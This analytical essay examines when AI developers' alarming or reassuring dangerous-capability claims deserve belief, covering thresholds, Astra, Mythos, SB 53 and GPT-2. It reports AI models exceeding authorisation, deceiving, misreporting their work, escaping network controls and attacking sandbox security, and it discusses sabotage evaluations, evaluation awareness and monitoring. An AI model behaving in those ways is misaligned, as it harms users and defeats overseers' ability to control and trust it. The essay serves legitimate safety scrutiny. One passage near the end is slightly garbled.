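The trial also tested older models. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 partway through, all of which are well over a year old. The participants weren't expert users either, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In some ways, though, the trial was easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, while an attacker would have to arrange everything alone.

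Commercial motive probably can't explain the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had one seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. The team was careful and the result is reassuring, but it is still weak evidence against a doubling.

The trial should also make readers more cautious about alarming quiz scores. Models were already beating experts on virology questions, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A high score shows that a model can answer the questions, but it can't show whether those answers would help a novice in a laboratory.

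### Do developers explain why a score is safe?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers did not explain how their test results supported their claims of safety. High scores may be compatible with safety, but that needs an explanation. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what score would have changed it. OpenAI also cited limited success in professional-level hacking challenges as a sign of safety, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after six multiple-choice biology tests, without comparing the model with people.

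Developers partly addressed this in their 2026 reports. The Mythos Preview card stated a limit for its protocol trial, so readers could see how far the model's users were from it. OpenAI also gave a specific reason for placing GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity: the models could not carry out a whole attack by themselves.

Some comparisons between models have become more useful too. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this gave little reassurance because Anthropic thought Opus 4 itself might be dangerous. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) reasoned that the model was below the threshold for automated AI research because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5 to be below that threshold, so the argument holds only if that earlier judgement was right.

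Developers still mostly don't say what results would change their minds, so a reader cannot tell how close a reassuring result came to being an alarming one. In a test for Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to plan work with viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Outsiders cannot tell what would cross the CB-2 threshold, as thezvi has complained. METR similarly objects that Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 never gives even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count against its conclusion.

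### Outside reviewers who agreed

Outsiders who examined developers' reassuring conclusions have often agreed with them. Anthropic concluded in a 2025 report that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report, including passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and agreed. METR also judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from earlier models and estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes.

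METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report is the most detailed. Of the 15 claims it rated, METR agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one. It also agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight of the claims. The claim it was uncertain about was that Opus 4.6 would very probably be unable to hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests. If that claim is false, clean results on the other tests mean less. METR's two main objections were that Anthropic had not studied evaluation awareness closely enough and that it had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's evidence for that limit came mainly from a small survey of its own staff.

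The survey came up again in METR's (2026) review of a separate Anthropic report, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

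These reviews support the developers' claims, and METR's agreement with a reassuring conclusion is a good reason to believe it more. But the reviews are not fully independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It also says that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Coverage is also uneven. The Next Web notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so.

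METR's agreement also rested partly on experience after release. In its summary of the sabotage review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone reading a system card on release day does not have that evidence, and neither does the developer deciding whether to release the model.

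## What does a finding of danger cost the developer, and how do thresholds change that cost?

An alarming result deserves extra belief for going against the developer's interests only if it hurt the developer more than it helped. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best documented case so far because the company published dated accounts of what it paused and why.

### What the Astra finding cost

Most of the consequences for OpenAI come from its own policy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so a finding of Critical interrupts research as well as sales.

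Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's precautionary announcement about Astra on 7 August 2026 committed the company to slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched.

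Some of this would have happened without the finding, so attributing all of it to the finding would overstate the burden OpenAI took on by being honest. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI linked a two-week pause in training, which covered part of Astra's training, to that incident. The new monitoring of training and tests also applied to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding added monitoring of all other work in which Astra used tools, along with the strictest security rules for anything involving Astra. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until 28 August, and gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

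OpenAI's precautions also burdened customers. The company limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions and warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that such mistakes could slow or stop work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for customers who had built Astra into their own software, the task would stop.

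The effect of regulatory attention is harder to estimate. OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, which lets officials see a product before it goes on sale. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes growing scrutiny over how experimental systems have behaved, including security breaches. A company would face most of that scrutiny whether or not it published its test results.

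The length of the delay is also uncertain because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning.

### A cancelled launch

In late September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The finding concerned a tendency rather than a capability. Giving up a launch is costly, and makes most sense if a company believes its own finding.

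OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the launch. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a failed launch could have cost the company more than a cancelled one. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The cancellation therefore looks more like a delay of some weeks than the loss of a product.

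The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a related fault. In testing, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles it had met out of its reports on its work, and OpenAI said it was investigating why. OpenAI had given poor reporting as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether the fault had become milder or the company had become more tolerant of it.

In a separate pause that autumn, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an incident. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be working offline got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a break of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training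 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was expensive, but OpenAI was responding to what the model had done. Announcing the pause added only embarrassment, so Justice Ginsburg's objection to Harris's confession applies here too.

### Net interest and the step at a threshold

A threshold can turn an alarming result from a gain for the developer into a loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attention an alarming result attracts is worth 20 units to a developer, perhaps because it advertises how capable the model is, and that the developer loses 100 units to delay, security work and restricted sales when a model first crosses a threshold. The developer then gains 20 units from an alarming result that crosses no threshold, but has a net loss of 80 from one that shows a first crossing.

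| What the developer reports | Gain | Cost | Net interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarming remark that triggers nothing | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| A first crossing of a threshold | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| A further alarm after the crossing | 20 | 5 | +15 |

Only a finding that a model has crossed a threshold resembles a statement against interest. An executive's remark to an interviewer that the next model frightens him belongs in the top row of the table, though it may sound graver than a dry sentence in a system card that delays a launch by a month.

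The sign of the developer's net interest affects how often it overstates. A developer with a clean test would lose 80 units by falsely reporting a threshold crossing, so it has little reason to do so, but it would gain 20 by making an alarming remark. In the earlier example, an alarm raised a reader's credence from 20% to 78% if the developer never overstated, but only to 44% if it overstated after one clean test in five. The 78% figure suits a reported crossing, and 44% is closer to what an alarming remark deserves.

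Crossing a danger threshold can cost a developer less than it sounds, and the cost changes over time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, the customer still got an answer, but from a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, mostly to stop it refusing harmless requests. In November, Help Net Security reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks in Fable 5.2 than in the previous version. As a developer gets better at blocking only dangerous requests, the same finding of danger costs it less, and so is weaker evidence that the developer is sincere.

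### Results just under the line

A sudden jump in the developer's losses at a threshold also makes reassuring results less reliable, especially those just below it. A developer whose model scores slightly over the threshold loses 80 units by saying so. If it can find a respectable reason to place the model slightly under, it loses nothing, and if it adds that the model came worryingly close, it may even gain the 20 units for attention. A few points on a test can therefore make a difference of 100 units. A developer has no need to shade a score far below the threshold and would struggle to explain away one far above it.

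Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, and a fair test would put ten models in each of three bands: 70 to 74, 75 to 79, and 80 to 84. Developers of the models in the top band rerun or reinterpret their tests until half of those models score just below 80. The 75 to 79 band now contains fifteen models, five of which belong in the top band. All ten models in the 70 to 74 band belong there. A reader should therefore trust a score of 72 much more than a score of 79, by more than the seven-point difference alone would justify.

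Economists call this pile-up bunching and have measured it in self-reported data. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) studied daily air pollution readings that Chinese cities published between 2001 and 2010. The government judged cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index was 100 or lower. About half the cities reported suspicious figures for airborne particles, with an unnatural break at the cut-off. The suspicious readings tended to come on days when they would have been hardest for an outsider to spot, which matches what Rogers and Stocken found for earnings forecasts.

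Those cities published a reading every day for years, so the bunching was visible. AI developers release only a handful of major models a year and keep changing their tests, so there are far too few comparable results to check for bunching. Readers have to judge individual cases, and the clearest is Anthropic's June 2026 decision about Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its CB-2 threshold while conceding that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can hold only because of the threshold's wording. The April version covered significant help with weapons that could cause catastrophes far worse than past ones. But the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which was in service when Mythos 5 launched, already used a test that is harder to meet, based on replacing rare experts. That test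 therefore seems to have governed the June decision on Mythos 5. Under the April wording, Anthropic would have come close to admitting that the model crossed the threshold, though the help it described might not extend to weapons that severe.

The admission about uplift triggered no new threshold by itself, though it sounds as if it goes against Anthropic's interest. The consequences came from the judgement that kept the model under CB-2, which is the sort of reassurance that readers have most reason to doubt.

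Several facts count in Anthropic's favor. The company volunteered that the judgement was much less clear than before, which a firm trying to stay under the threshold would more likely have kept to itself. It also put strong biology safeguards on the version it sold to everyone. In September, Anthropic made the same CB-2 judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. If crossing the threshold would have required little beyond those safeguards, Anthropic had little to gain by avoiding it. To decide how far to discount the judgement, an outsider needs to estimate what else a crossing would have required, and Anthropic is much better placed to make that estimate.

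The same worry is stronger for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR's central estimate fell just short of a doubling, and thezvi disputed Anthropic's conclusion.

### Precautionary designations

A developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold can treat it as though it has, as a precaution. This is often the most conscientious choice, but it also has advantages for the developer.

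In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of security and deployment rules. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed these rules, but could no longer rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. It treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

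Both companies put the product on sale the same day. They had built most of the safeguards beforehand, and OpenAI had warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. If a developer has already spent 70 of the 100 units before it announces the finding, the announcement costs only the other 30, and the developer's net interest in announcing is −10 rather than −80. Anthropic had also slightly loosened its requirements eight days before the Opus 4 launch, when it revised its policy to exclude some kinds of theft by insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

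A precautionary designation also saves a developer some trouble. Showing that a model is safely under a threshold, or clearly over it, requires expensive trials with human participants, which may still be inconclusive. Anthropic said at the time that adopting the higher standard early makes releasing models simpler. The claim is also very hard to prove wrong, because "we cannot rule it out" remains true even if the model later turns out to be harmless. Once the safeguards existed, a company that wanted to appear responsible, or to hint that its product was powerful, could do so this way with little effort.

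With Astra, by contrast, the precautionary announcement on 7 August set off the stricter controls and the pauses, while the finding on 1 September came when OpenAI had finished much of that work and was about to release the model. If the announcement cost 90 of the 100 units and the finding cost 10, OpenAI's net interests in making them were −70 and +10, so only the announcement, the weaker claim, went against its interest. The finding is still more credible about the danger itself because OpenAI had more test results by then, but its cost to OpenAI adds little reason to believe it.

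A reader can't tell from the words "precautionary" and "determined" alone how much a finding burdened the developer. They have to find out which restrictions began because of the announcement and which were already in place. The designation brought new safeguards but no visible delay for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, while for Astra it stopped work inside the company.

### Cheap bad news after the crossing

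When a company already has to report bad news, adding more may do it little further harm. In one version of this, which accountants call a "big bath", a company having a poor year loads extra losses into it so that later years look better.

Bonus schemes give managers a reason to make a bad year look worse, because many pay nothing unless profit reaches a minimum. A manager who will miss the minimum anyway loses no bonus by missing it by more, and can improve next year's figures by recording next year's costs now. *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1985) found that managers below the minimum tended to make accounting choices that lowered reported profit. *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) found no sign of this below the minimum, but did find that managers held reported profit down once their bonuses had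 reached the maximum.

The evidence about changes of leadership applies more closely to AI. Pourciau (1993), in *Earnings Management and Nonroutine Executive Changes*, found that executives who took over outside a planned succession tended to lower reported profits in the year they arrived and raise them in the next. New executives can blame a bad first year on their predecessors and take credit for the recovery.

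AI developers are in a similar position when they launch a model and publish poor results for its predecessor. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards removed, tried this in 56% of tests. This alarming result appeared in the announcement of Astra, which never tried. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 follow the same pattern. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the new model used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

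None of this suggests that the companies made up the older models' failures. A comparison needs a baseline, and OpenAI built its test only after the Hugging Face incident. But a poor result for an older model makes the newer one look better, so it doesn't deserve the extra trust readers would give a result that hurt the company.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a developer may have less to lose from a designation once an earlier model has received it. OpenAI found in November that the new model was also Critical in cybersecurity. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but Infobae reports that no model managed to attack a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. In July, OpenAI had relied on a similar failure to place GPT-5.6 below Critical. Both decisions could be right, because carrying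 out a whole attack is only one of the two ways to qualify as Critical. Still, OpenAI had much more to lose from the designation in July, when none of its models had ever received it.

A further finding of danger also burdens the developer. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. thezvi quotes its plan to give the version with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to be rated High in AI self-improvement, and thezvi praised the company for admitting this rather than dodging it. Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central system that can watch and stop the model's work. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway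 for a model at Critical in cybersecurity, so crossing the second threshold probably added less work than it would have alone.

### When the consequences become softer

A developer that writes its own policy can also change the consequences of crossing a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it responds to dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

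Under the old pledge, admitting that a model had become too dangerous for its safeguards could have stopped Anthropic's main business, but under the new policy it does so only if Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals. How much the admission would hurt Anthropic therefore depends partly on how its rivals are doing. Outsiders can rarely judge Anthropic's lead, because it would consist largely of unreleased models.

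When admitting danger has milder consequences for a developer, its alarms become weaker evidence and its reassurances become stronger evidence. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a developer facing harsh consequences hides half its findings of danger and never invents one. A reader should then put the chance that the model is dangerous at 78% after an alarm and 14% after a reassurance. If milder consequences lead the developer to hide only a tenth of its findings but report danger after one clean test in 20, those figures fall to 64% and 9%. The reassurance is more convincing because a clean report is now less likely to conceal a finding of danger.

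Supporters of softer rules can use this to argue that a strict pause punishes honesty. If a company expects that reporting danger will delay it by a year, its staff will feel some pressure to conclude that the evidence is unclear. The objection is that thresholds exist to change what the company does. If a finding of danger doesn't hold anything up, the developer may be more candid, but the public is still exposed to the same dangerous model.

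Some recent admissions seem to have done little harm to the developers that made them. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that behave in ways their developer does not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and announced the release of Fable 5.1 in the same document. The admission was useful and probably sincere, but Anthropic did not delay a release when it made it, so it is less persuasive than OpenAI's announcement of 7 August.

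### Penalties for false statements

The law can make it expensive for developers to mislead the public, whether by overstating or understating danger. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

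As enacted, the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers are also forbidden from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban on false statements applies to both alarming and reassuring ones, so a developer could break the law by inventing a danger as well as by hiding one.

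The law exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, as it should, because dangerous capability tests are so unreliable. It also means the law has the least effect on results near a threshold. A company that fabricated a score would be exposed to liability, but one that studied ambiguous evidence and concluded that its model was just below the threshold would have a good defence.

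Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue limit, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the invented units, hiding a first crossing saves a developer 80. If the state had a 30% chance of catching it and the penalty were worth 400, the expected penalty would be 120, so the developer would do better to be honest. If the penalty were worth 10, the expected penalty would be only 3. A $1 million fine seems much closer to the second case, although customers and investors might punish a proven lie more heavily than the state would. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which may raise the chance of getting caught.

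Penalties of this kind would make reassuring results more credible without making alarming ones less so. A developer that found danger would lose less by reporting it than by hiding it, so fewer developers would hide danger behind a reassuring result. Alarming results would remain credible because a developer that found no danger would still lose 80 units by falsely reporting that its model had crossed the threshold.

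Under SB 53, a large developer can also face the same penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. A company that has promised to pause at a threshold therefore takes on some legal risk if it reports reaching that threshold and carries on. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

### Testing a rival's models

When a developer tests a competitor's model instead of its own, it benefits from alarming results, so the reassuring ones are those that go against its interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were both in this position in mid-2025, when they ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both published the results on 27 August.

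Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. They had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated with simulated users who asked for help with things like making bombs or planning attacks. In most cases, a simple direct request was enough.

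On motive alone, the praise for o3 deserves more belief than the criticism of GPT-4.1. The design of the tests supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used its own tools, and a version of Claude both wrote the scenarios and scored the answers. The scoring model couldn't normally see which model it was judging, but any hidden preference for Claude's writing style would have favoured Anthropic's models, and o3 still did well. Bowman and colleagues also reported unflattering results for Anthropic's own models. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or give in to them, and Claude Opus 4 was the most likely, by a modest margin, to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to.

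Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4.1 has some value even though it suits the company. Anthropic published examples of the conversations, and anyone with access to the same model could try similar requests, so readers have less need to trust the company's motives. Some of the complaints also favoured Claude less than others. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours as the GPT models, though it resisted more and usually needed a more elaborate excuse before it complied.

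OpenAI's companion report also had mixed results. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request. But they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

The two companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of misunderstandings, which probably made the reports more accurate. But each knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models, and may have softened its own report to avoid a harsh reply. Taking part was also voluntary, and each company would have agreed more readily if it expected no disaster. Bowman and colleagues avoided precise comparisons partly because they knew their own models better and had more access to them. A tester with less access is also more likely to miss problems, so a result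 can be reassuring only because nobody found the problem, even when the tester is a rival with commercial reasons to find fault.

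## When does a developer gain by overstating danger?

A developer gains by overstating danger when the attention helps it more than any resulting delay or restriction hurts it. The invented figures for net interest set the benefit of that attention at 20 units but don't specify its source. The benefit could come from customers, investors or lawmakers, from a reputation for care, or from a respectable excuse for a shortage of computing power. The evidence is stronger for some of these gains than for others.

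### What alarm can buy

The best-supported gain is in cybersecurity, where a dangerous capability is also a product feature, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a sales page from November 2026, lists the model's scores on two hacking tests. For one of them, it also lists a lower score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, though each company's models faced different tasks. The page quotes a price and warns that people could misuse the model for cyberattacks. A security team looking for a supplier might well see that warning as a reason to buy the model.

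The evidence about investors is weaker. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the company described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as too dangerous to release, but he gave no figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before that announcement, so investors had another reason to pay more.

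A large developer could also gain if alarm led governments to write rules that it can afford to follow and a small rival can't. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, and the heads of most of the largest technology companies have played down catastrophic risks. If fear reliably produced rules that suited these companies, more of them would spread it. A government that believes a warning may also restrict the company that gave it.

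A reputation for care probably helps a company hire people and win cautious customers. But honest developers earn that reputation in the same way as exaggerating ones, so benefiting from it is poor evidence that a developer has exaggerated.

Finally, a company that can't run a new model for everyone who wants it might prefer to say the model is too dangerous to release. Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, or that the model wasn't ready. Anthropic's pricing fits a shortage, but it fits ordinary commercial practice about as well. The company set a high price for the model, and when it opened a successor to the public in June, ForkLog reported that subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until 22 June, unless Anthropic extended the offer.

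A shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic was charging about two-thirds less for a model of this class. It sold Fable 5.2 to everyone but still sold Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, which a shortage also doesn't explain well.

### GPT-2, withheld and then released

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a passage for a page or more in a similar style. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and published a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse,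 spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI hedged its warning about GPT-2. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

But OpenAI did not measure how much more harm a propagandist could do with GPT-2 than without it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the company's release strategy that month. It warned that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, there were risks in "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

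Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then outside partners had studied it. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full version scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", apart from some discussion of spam and phishing, and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

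People did misuse the next model, GPT-3, but not quite in the way OpenAI had prepared for. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups who had tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. Some wanted to promote dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies.

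Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, later called the original fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*, though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from each release. OpenAI had already described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's apparent power, in a passage Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Zvi thinks people will learn the wrong lesson if they remember only that OpenAI looked silly and don't work out why the decision was wrong. Altman is probably right about GPT-2, but he has an interest in saying so, because he now sells far stronger models and benefits if old fears look foolish.

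OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 may have been strategic. OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model, since it didn't start selling outside developers access to its models until 2020, and it gained a good deal of attention. It ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

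Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave the magazine a different justification. He said the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Clark may well have been sincere, but such an example is worth setting even if the model turns out to be harmless. Because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to set an example, the decision was weaker evidence that the model was dangerous.

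### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

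Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in free use and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). The $100 million is calculated at Anthropic's own prices, so the free use probably cost the company less than that. It also introduced large customers to a product they would later have to pay for.

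In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mythos Preview found the flaw in one of about a thousand runs, which together cost less than $20,000. In another test, the researchers asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

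They also acknowledged some of the limits. They thought a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, would be hard to exploit, and they reported that the model had failed to build a working attack from a flaw in software that runs virtual machines.

The press coverage went further than Anthropic had. Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had concluded in the system card that catastrophic risks "remain low". That judgement covered weapons, misaligned models and automated research, not hacking, but few readers who learned of the model from Friedman's column would have known that the card included any reassurance.

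### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic had left out information outsiders needed to judge its claims, such as how often the model reported flaws that weren't real. Anthropic could not safely publish more than 99% of the flaws because they were still unpatched, so readers had to take the total largely on trust.

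Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer. Most of the flaws they described involve errors in how a program uses memory, and a standard tool can confirm them automatically. When they sent Firefox's makers 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, all proved real. For Mythos Preview, security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic chose and paid the contractors, and it sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample of the thousands. Agreement about severity is also not quite the figure Khlaaf wanted.

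The researchers also published cryptographic hashes of some of their unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, and anyone can then use the hash to confirm that the document is the one the company held in April. A company that had invented its findings would have had no real flaws to publish by the deadline, though a hash can't show that a flaw is serious.

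Marcus made three objections the day after Friedman's column... in Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was…*

A short post from April 2026 pointed out that Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview without "sandboxing", the barriers that stop a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The post added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

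The first objection is a fair one to make about the Firefox test, which used a copy of part of the browser without some of its defences. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of its attempts, but nearly always through the same two flaws, both since repaired. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The objection doesn't cover another attack that Carlini and colleagues described, which chained four flaws together to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They did not name the browser, so outsiders could not check the claim at the time.

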